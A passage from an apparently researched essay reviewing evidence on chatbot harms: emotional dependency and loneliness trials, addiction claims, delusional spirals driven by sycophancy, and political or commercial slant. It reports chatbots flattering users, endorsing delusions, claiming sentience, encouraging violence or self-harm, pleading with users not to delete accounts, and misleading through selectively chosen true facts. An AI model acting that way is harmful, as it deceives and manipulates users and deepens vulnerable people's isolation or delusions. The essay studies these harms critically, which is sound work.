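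The researchers randomly assigned participants to warm or cold models, emotional or political topics, and memory or no memory, but they didn't randomise who entered the month-long trial and who entered the single-session study. At the end of each study, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to their AI before the servers shut down. After a month, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice those after a single session. Emotional health was also better after a month of political conversations than in the single-session study, but no better after a month of emotional ones. Kirk and colleagues read this as a hint that emotional conversations make people miss an opportunity without directly harming them. It is only a hint because people willing to sign up for 21 sessions may differ from people who sign up for one.

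### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant, then sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rises** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking falls** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call the bottom left cell the dependency profile. To express how much warmth added to it, they used the number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology:

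number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the unexposed)

For every 23 people given a warm model rather than a cold one, one extra person had the profile. That is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, and the published odds ratio implies that the share rose from roughly 21% to 25%. The figure was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. For people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, it was 11, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a considerably stronger effect, but it is about what one would expect from adding the two separate effects, so there is little sign that warmth and emotional talk strengthen each other's effects.

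"Dependency" is too strong a word for what this measure captures. The main classification counted only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 would have the profile. A person could have it without neglecting a friend, losing sleep or trying and failing to stop. The comparison is with a cold chatbot, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many more people would have the profile if a group that used no chatbot started using one.

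Roughly 18% of the lowest-risk group, who debated government policy with a curt chatbot, fit the profile. It is hard to believe that so many of them were becoming dependent on it, so some of the profile must be ordinary drift in people's answers. The tests were also one-sided, meaning that they looked only for an increase. The result for warmth alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline on the more usual two-sided test.

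Still, ordinary drift should affect the warm and cold groups alike, and more people in the warm group had the profile, as the theory had predicted. That seems a good reason to run the experiment for a year, but it doesn't justify telling a hundred million users that one in 23 of them is dependent.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

A four-week trial at the MIT Media Lab, run with help from OpenAI researchers, shows how easily randomized and non-randomized evidence can be confused. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine groups, each combining one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with one type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

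In the revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any of the assigned conditions. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This second result is more alarming, but it is a correlation. Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, but they chose how long to talk, and a lonely person might well talk for longer. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also could not show how a month without one would have affected participants.

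Following people for longer can help establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more.

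Folk and Dunn suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Their data fit that idea, but they also fit the idea that lonely people look for company wherever they can get it. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), they took account of major life events such as a breakup or a move, which removes some of the obvious alternative explanations. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, which is warranted because the result appears on one question and disappears on a better scale.

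A French experiment gives stronger evidence. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The preregistered study had 12,365 participants. The AI group rated their conversations as pleasant but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

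Random assignment addresses the question that the other studies left open, and the findings on meals and company are consistent with displacement. The trial can't show why it happened. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which leaves a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. Being told to discuss their personal lives with a chatbot every day may also have made participants notice how lonely they were. That might explain their answers about loneliness, but it doesn't easily explain why they ate alone more often.

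### Compared with what

Ben Tappin objects to most of this literature in his 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* He argues that a chatbot has no fixed effect on its users. An effect is always the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and researchers choose the "otherwise" when they choose a control group. A different control group may change the size of the effect, or even turn it from a harm into a benefit.

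In an experiment that De Freitas and colleagues first described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and didn't fall in the other two. A reader could accurately report either that chatbots relieve loneliness or that they do so no better than an anonymous stranger.

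Two further trials add other comparisons. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes an experiment led by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, in which new students texted every day with either a supportive chatbot or another student picked at random. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with a companion bot or play word games for three weeks. Lined up by control group, the randomised results look like this:

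| What the control group did | Loneliness in the chatbot group, by comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts for 15 minutes | Lower | Tappin |
| Talked to an anonymous stranger for 15 minutes | About the same | Tappin |
| Carried on as usual for a week | Lower on most days | Tappin |
| Played word games for three weeks | About the same | *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) |
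| Texted a random fellow student every day | Higher, since only the students with a human partner became less lonely | Osmonbekov |
| Carried on as usual for four weeks | Higher | Fréget and colleagues |

The table mostly supports Tappin's argument, but the argument doesn't explain why two trials with nearly the same control condition got opposite results. People who carried on as usual were lonelier than chatbot users in a one-week study and less lonely in a four-week one. The difference in length could be the reason, since a chatbot might comfort people for a few days but take the place of their friends over a month. That would fit the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues measured. But the studies also differed in their participants, chatbots and conversations, so a single trial would need to measure both effects to show whether length was the reason.

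Tappin thinks the right comparison for judging the effect on society is whatever people would have been doing instead. The French control group did what they would have done anyway, so this trial is hard to dismiss on his grounds. But it measures the effect on people who talked to an AI because a researcher asked them to. People who seek one out on their own may have worse alternatives.

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, and eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Asked about their alternatives, some said they had lost their insurance or faced waiting lists of several months. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, and others didn't want to be the friend who always has problems. One participant had nobody else to talk to and wouldn't wish that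 on anyone, but for most, the chatbot filled gaps in the support they had, such as the hours when no therapist was available.

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed eighteen people who confide in chatbots, and their accounts suggest how dependence might begin. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and gradually began to confide. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," one said. Several described becoming dependent or getting one-sided validation, and carried on because nothing better was available. Vecchione and colleagues point out that what an outsider could call over-reliance may reflect the failure of other kinds of support. Because the study covers eighteen people, all chosen because they use chatbots this way, it can't show how common these experiences are or what would have happened to the participants without a chatbot.

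Companion chatbots may harm people who have few friends, as well as those who have friends to neglect. Stanford researchers studied survey answers from 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, along with conversations that users had donated. Their results suggest that companions may reinforce loneliness particularly in people with limited social networks, according to ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). The users weren't randomly assigned, so the lonelier ones may simply have had more reason to use the service. But in a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them thinking about suicide, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

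### Whether it is addiction

Some researchers go further and speak of addiction. Karen Shen, Dongwook Yoon and their colleagues at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or let their work and relationships suffer. One reported chest pain when not chatting. Shen considers the study the first strong case for AI addiction.

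The study is strong evidence that such people exist. Because every post came from someone who had already used the word "addicted", it can't show how common the problem is, or whether a clinician would agree with the self-diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is currently no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. The review also finds that some researchers define the condition using psychiatry's criteria for behavioural addictions, while others adapt definitions from problematic gaming or internet use.

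*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' grief and anger after Replika removed its erotic role-play to withdrawal, though it adds that the reaction may not amount to anything diagnosable. Sceptics reasonably question whether this is evidence of withdrawal. People also grieve for pets, football clubs and cancelled television series. Their grief shows that they valued what they lost, but grief alone doesn't show that they had lost control over using it.

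In psychology, attachment often means more than fondness. It usually involves turning to one particular figure for safety and comfort when in distress. Being sad that a week's conversations have ended, or feeling that an AI understands you, is much less than that. Surveys that find "signs of dependence" among people who report a good relationship with their companion bot are also weak because they sample its enthusiasts. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites one such survey of 123 Replika users, whom researchers recruited from social media groups devoted to companion chatbots.

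Guingrich and Graziano's trial offers some evidence against the theory that AI companions are addictive. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games used as a control had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was small, and its participants hadn't sought out a companion for themselves. Still, the comparison is a reminder that people form habits around many harmless things.

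Kirk and colleagues don't claim to have found addiction either. They note that severe dependency means pursuing something despite harm to oneself, which they didn't observe. They also note that larger doses of a drug typically deepen dependence, whereas their participants recoiled from the warmest model. They think displacement may be the better description. If so, the dispute over the word "addiction" matters less than it seems, because someone can lose a good deal of human company without meeting any criterion for it. For example, they might eat alone more often because of a pleasant nightly chat that they could easily give up.

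### Whether a single reply would have looked wrong

In every conversation, Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. The month-long trial produced more than 37,000 rated conversations, and participants pressed the button only for technical problems.

That is close to a direct test of the legibility argument, and the argument fails for this harm, if it is a harm. Users became more attached and wanted more companionship from AI, but none complained about either. They had just talked to a friendly chatbot for a few minutes and had nothing to report. The French participants probably had nothing to report either, since they rated their conversations as pleasant during a month in which they became lonelier.

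The vector was trained to produce claims of lived experience, so some replies contained falsehoods that a stranger could recognise from a screenshot, such as a chatbot claiming to remember its own heartbreak. Some products are designed more crudely. According to UBC News, users who tried to delete their Character.AI account saw a message that they would lose "the love we shared". That message is plainly objectionable and easy to remove. But banning false memories and emotional pleas to stay would leave the jokes, the patience and the interest in the user's day, and people were drawn most strongly to moderate warmth.

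Warmth is easier to measure than its effects. The automated grader in Kirk and colleagues' study scored relationship-seeking one reply at a time, and a developer could score every new model the same way. But these scores don't show how much warmth is too much, or for whom, so setting a limit requires studies with control groups and months of follow-up. A developer that trains a model on the replies people like best in a brief test would be measuring their response to warmth when it appeals to them most.

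## Gradual reinforcement of delusions

In a delusional spiral, a person grows increasingly sure of something false during a long exchange with a chatbot, and the chatbot's replies increasingly treat it as fact. Emotional dependence needn't involve such a change in belief. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 such cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

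News reports often call this "AI psychosis". "Delusion", meaning a fixed belief that contrary evidence doesn't change, is the safer word for what the studies below examine, because psychosis usually also involves hallucinations or disorganised thought.

### How the loop works

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her colleagues stop talking when she walks in. The chatbot replies that her instincts deserve attention and suggests writing down when it happens. She comes back with a list of dates and says her colleagues are planning something, and the chatbot points out a pattern in the dates. A week later she wonders whether she is imagining it all. By then the conversation contains a dozen replies in which the chatbot treats the pattern as real, and it tends to stay consistent with them in its next reply.

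*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces the agreement to training. Developers ask people to rate sample replies, then train the model to produce more like the ones rated highly. People like to hear what they already believe, so the model learns to agree with them. It also bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the woman's growing certainty and the chatbot's own earlier answers both shape the next one. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

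Dohnány and colleagues tested this idea by having the language model GPT-4o-mini play both user and chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying incident at work. Paranoia in the simulated user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa. This shows that such a loop can occur in text, but it is weak evidence about people, because the user was simulated and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

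### Why even a perfect reasoner could spiral

Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether a spiral requires any error of reasoning on the user's part. They modelled a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the true answer is yes. She starts at 50% and talks to a bot for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. She states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with a probability of 70% and otherwise says the opposite.
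2. The bot privately draws two facts, like headlines from that day's news. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, it reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
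4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The bot's rate of sycophancy is π, and Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. The user does not know about π and takes every reply as an impartial report. The bot only validates each statement as it comes and does not try to convince her of anything in particular. A spiral is "catastrophic" if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

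Under these settings, a reply that supports the falsehood multiplies its odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a reply that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. Going from even odds to 99% takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. With an impartial bot, the chance of this happening is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Sycophancy changes the odds of the next reply:

chance that a reply supports the truth = (1 − π) × 0.6 + π × (her confidence in the truth)

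If π is 0.5, this chance drops below one half once her confidence in the truth falls below 40%. If misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by just two, her confidence falls from 50% to 31%. The next reply is then more likely to mislead her than to inform her, and by the time she is nearly convinced of the falsehood, about 70% of replies support it. She may still recover by luck.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π. Spirals became more common as π rose, and were significantly more common than with an impartial bot even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 half of all users spiralled, because the bot confirmed whichever opinion the user happened to voice first. A bot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, caused fewer spirals at every level of π, so the agreement did harm beyond that of the false information.

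### Why truthful replies and warnings don't solve it

In the model, stopping the bot from making things up made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as π rose, with a significant increase at π = 0.1. A bot limited to the truth can still mislead by choosing which facts to report. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so if the bot can choose between two, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. With ten facts the chance is over 99%, and a chatbot with internet access has many more to choose from.

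The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues told a second user everything about the bot's strategy except the value of π, which she had to work out as she went. She spiralled much less often than the unsuspecting user, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. At higher values the flattery became so obvious that she learned to ignore it.

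The user can't see through moderate flattery while she keeps voicing the same false belief, because a true belief and less flattery would produce the same share of supportive replies. Suppose that, when it isn't flattering her, the bot supports a false belief 40% of the time and a true one 60% of the time. If 70% of the replies support her, the belief could be false and the bot flattering her half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7), or the belief could be true and the bot flattering her a quarter of the time (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.7). To tell these cases apart, she would have to state the opposite opinion and see how the bot replies, but she does this less often as she becomes surer.

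Combining the remedies didn't remove the effect either. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 upwards, and a flattering chatbot that said only true things misled the forewarned user more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. Real users fit the pattern at least loosely. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

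### What the result depends on

The model only works if the user states her current belief in every round, because otherwise the bot has no belief to affirm. It also assumes that she never forgets what she has learned, but chatbots' effects on opinion usually fade within months.

More importantly, the bot is her only source of evidence. Suppose a friend also offered her facts, each as informative as one of the bot's. When π is 0.5 and she is nearly convinced of the falsehood, each reply moves her away from the truth, on average, about twice as far as one of the friend's facts moves her back, so she would need more than two such facts for every reply. Someone with a job and a talkative family might get them, but a person who has withdrawn from everyone and exchanges hundreds of messages a day with a chatbot probably won't.

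The model's most important assumption is that the user starts at 50%. Few people are undecided about whether they are a prophet. A user who is 99% sure that she isn't one will nearly always say so, and a sycophantic bot will agree with her. The model explains how a serious suspicion can harden into certainty, but not how an outlandish idea becomes a serious suspicion. Chandra and colleagues report that spirals become rarer in every condition if the user starts out more confident of the truth, though the differences between conditions keep the same pattern.

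They also say they set the parameters arbitrarily, within plausible limits, so the percentages are not estimates of anyone's risk. I would qualify their claim that humans can resist no better than an ideal reasoner.

 
A stubborn person who ignores whatever the chatbot says reasons badly by Bayes' rule and is perfectly safe from this kind of spiral.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

The best evidence about real spirals comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the messages whose model they could identify came from GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might do, such as express romantic interest or endorse a delusion,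 and had a language model apply them. The language model matched the majority of three human raters on 78% of a sample of 560 decisions.

Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% of their messages they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long.

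Many of the stories began harmlessly. One person was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. Another wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's personas. A third discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

The researchers recruited these people through the Human Line Project, referrals from journalists and a survey about chatbot harms, and they excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They therefore can't say how common spirals are, or whether sycophancy was more frequent in these chats than in ordinary ones. The missing comparison matters because the sycophancy codes include summarising what the user has just said. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, but many harmless replies do it too. The study has no diagnoses or medical outcomes,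 and one participant supplied 31% of the messages.

### What keeps a delusional conversation going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same group to study how chatbots and users influence each other. They labelled whether each of 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and users in 15.3%. They then estimated how much each endorsement raised the log-odds of later ones and how quickly that influence faded.

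| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon vanished. The chatbot's own endorsements of delusions had a much weaker initial effect on its later replies, but that effect lasted more than five times as long. It accumulated because the chatbot made new endorsements before the influence of the old ones had faded. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the accumulated influence exceeded 2 log-odds, which for a typical participant is enough to raise the chance that a reply endorses a delusion from about 7% to 36%.

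Chandra and colleagues modelled a chatbot that has no memory and responds only to the opinion the user has just stated, so if the user voices a doubt, it validates the doubt. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier replies may instead argue the user out of the doubt. Something like this happened to one person in the logs, who brought articles and accounts from acquaintances as evidence against the chatbot's sentience. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered.

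The ranking of the four pathways is less certain than it appears in the table. A conversation about a delusional subject may stay on that subject for many turns, which would look like the chatbot influencing itself. The classifier also processed each message together with the three before it, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. Still, Mehta and colleagues sensibly conclude that tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids one.

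### How much models differ

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in the ordinary ChatGPT window and through the API, which programmers use to connect software to a model. Nearly all automated tests use the API, although nearly all ordinary users use the window. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every reply in the 56 conversations.

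In the ChatGPT window, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 on a severity-weighted count of sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about mislabelled vials. A later reply described the memo as reading like a real leak and offered to add a fake official denial. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. When the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, GPT-5 responded positively and didn't question how the user was still typing.

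GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. A researcher who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how much ChatGPT's users gained from the newer model. The test date made an even bigger difference. When GPT-5 was tested through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about the same ratio, although the model's name hadn't changed.

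These results come from a small number of conversations with a simulated user, and the two human graders' scores for individual turns correlated at only 0.41. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which they suspect makes delusions worse.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations, taking 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people who had spiralled into delusion. For each user message, a newer model was given the conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The newest models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, in excerpts chosen for that behaviour.

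| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in most of its replies, and GPT-5.4 almost never did. The excerpts were full of endorsements from the original chatbot, so GPT-5.4's result also shows that a model can avoid endorsing delusions even when it joins a delusional conversation partway through. A low score for endorsing delusions does not by itself make a model safe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, did well on that measure but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies.

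The comparison with the original replies exaggerates the progress. The researchers chose excerpts because they contained bad replies, so almost any new attempt would look better. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, did far better the second time. Part of the gap may also come from features of the real product that the test left out, such as memory, in which case the test would understate what users encounter.

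Short excerpts are also an easier test than full conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages before the excerpts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. They estimate that each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how much of it the earlier replies already contained. Twenty messages is a tiny fraction of the longest conversation in the logs, which had 5,067.

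### Whether the harm is statistical or only private

In one of these logs, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Moore and colleagues found that, across 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one passage of their paper gives the second figure as 17%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases.

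This supports the view that delusional spirals are an ordinary harm that is easy to recognize but happens in private, like the deaths that followed months of unseen conversations with ChatGPT. More than a quarter of chatbot messages in the logs endorsed a delusion, so a stranger who read a page or two would often have found one. The large differences between models also support this view. *DelusionEval* grades one reply at a time, and developers can train against a fault they can measure in single replies.

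The harm can also reasonably be called statistical. Trained raters who saw a message and the three before it agreed only moderately on whether it endorsed a delusion, scoring 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some conversations began as fiction or role-play and turned into sincere belief so gradually that no single message marks the change. Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model in the same family, used this ambiguity between fiction and sincere belief to justify a bad reply. In its reasoning text, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive. Dohnány and colleagues add that the filters companies run on live conversations catch overtly harmful messages but are relatively insensitive to beliefs that strengthen slowly.

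The clearest example of a harm visible only across many replies is the truthful flatterer in a simulation by Chandra and colleagues. It selects which facts to report, but each one is accurate, so a reviewer checking them individually would find no fault. The logs of real chats contain many false and reckless replies, and they don't show that anyone has become delusional from selected truths alone.

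On this evidence, the later stages of a spiral are mostly a private harm, while the early stages are partly a statistical one. A developer could catch the later stages by having software read conversations for claims of sentience or encouragement of violence, though it would raise many false alarms. When the researchers checked 133 messages that their classifier had flagged as violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. But by the time a reply is plainly alarming, the user may already be convinced. To intervene earlier, the developer has to recognise a spiral while it still looks like any other enthusiastic conversation about physics, and nearly all of those are harmless.

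### Whether chatbots cause delusions or make them worse

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots existed. A paper from 1919 described a patient with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was connected to the bed by invisible wires. Radio and television later supplied material for delusions without necessarily causing them. The same might be true of chatbots, in which case these users would have become deluded anyway and only expressed their delusions to ChatGPT.

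Mehta and colleagues tested this possibility by removing the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model. The model then fitted the logs significantly worse, so the chatbot's messages helped predict the user's later messages, even after accounting for the user's own earlier ones. They say this does not prove causation. A developing manic episode could drive the whole sequence. The classifier might also miss hints of a delusion in a user's message that the chatbot then picks up, which would make the delusion seem to have started with the chatbot. An experiment could settle whether chatbots cause this, but no ethics committee would approve an attempt to make people delusional.

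It also isn't obvious what the chatbot should have written instead, since Mehta and colleagues note that flatly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. To show that an agreeable reply did harm, one would need to know how the same person would have responded to a better one.

A middle position is that chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability. On the stress-vulnerability view of mental illness, stress can tip a susceptible person into an episode. Dohnány and colleagues give reasons why a chatbot might have this effect. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Many people with psychiatric conditions are isolated, so they have more time for the chatbot and fewer friends to contradict it. Two of the paper's authors have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. Their account isn't a neutral count of cases, but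 they aren't hostile to the industry, since three of them work at Microsoft or Google DeepMind.

Torres had no history of mental illness, but no one has a history of episodes before their first, and he was already taking ketamine, which can distort perception by itself. His case shows that a company can't identify everyone at risk by asking about past diagnoses, but not that a chatbot can make just anyone delusional.

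The middle position fits the evidence best. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Whether they become a clinical problem depends on how firmly people hold them, how much time people spend on them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that discusses a strange idea all night and agrees with it could plausibly increase all three. Chatbots could therefore make many delusional episodes longer and more dangerous without increasing the number of people who ever have one, and a health service that counted only new diagnoses would miss this harm.

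## Political and commercial slant

In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a truthful but flattering chatbot chose accurate facts that supported whatever the user already believed. A chatbot could also choose facts that favor one political party or seller, no matter who is asking. Slant is a consistent tilt of this kind, small enough to go unnoticed in any single answer. It can affect even someone who isn't vulnerable and asks only one question about a tax.

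### How a tilt gets into the answers

A chatbot can be slanted without anyone intending it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and if that text contains more or better arguments for one policy than for its rival, the model's answers may favour that policy too. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that a model trained on far more text about some products than about others may accidentally steer shoppers towards them.

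Developers then pay people to refine the model's answers, and these workers can add their own bias. The Washington Post noted this in an investigation summarised in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*. If most of the workers share a political outlook, they may unknowingly judge a reply that fits it to be slightly better written.

Written instructions are more deliberate. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it uses the system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms. It also says it rewards the model in training for answers that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal.

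The same tools could push a model the other way. In the Post's test, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave left-leaning answers but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that this position matches Musk's own and infers that someone intervened on that subject. The inference is plausible, but a match on one topic could be a coincidence.

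A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a slant from the pages it finds. Two news researchers writing in Politico say that leading chatbots cite partisan websites in what look like neutral news summaries, according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). Poor information can also produce a slant without any partisan source. *Polistemics* (2026) describes a test of how well models relay political information in Germany and the Netherlands. With good information, scores for individual German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. Without it, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others. The gaps between parties came mostly from misplaced confidence and misreporting of the material, and hardly at all from biased language.

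Finally, payment can slant a chatbot's answers. A seller might buy a place at the top of a list, or a developer might tell the model to speak well of certain products. Commercial ties can also have a less direct effect. Werner and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer, which could lead ChatGPT's users towards that publisher's news outlets even if nobody meant to favour them.

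### Slant without a false sentence

Suppose two toasters both brown bread evenly, and a few buyers of each have complained about a sticking lever. A chatbot writes that the first "browns evenly and has a two-year guarantee" and that the second "browns evenly, though some buyers report a sticking lever". Both statements are true, but the chatbot mentions the fault only for the second toaster. A shopper would need to know the reviews of both to notice the omission.

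The order of the facts matters too. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of a politician's speech that was well received but contained some controversial claims. A sentence that ends with the good reception leaves a better impression than one that ends with the controversy, even if the words and facts are the same. The researchers also describe adding caveats to only one side's case and holding one side to a higher standard of proof. They argue that each choice can be defensible by itself, and that the bias shows only in aggregate.

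OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists one-sided framing and selective evidence among the ways a reply can be biased even when the individual facts in it are correct. Fact-checking would therefore miss much of the bias.

### Asking the same question from both sides

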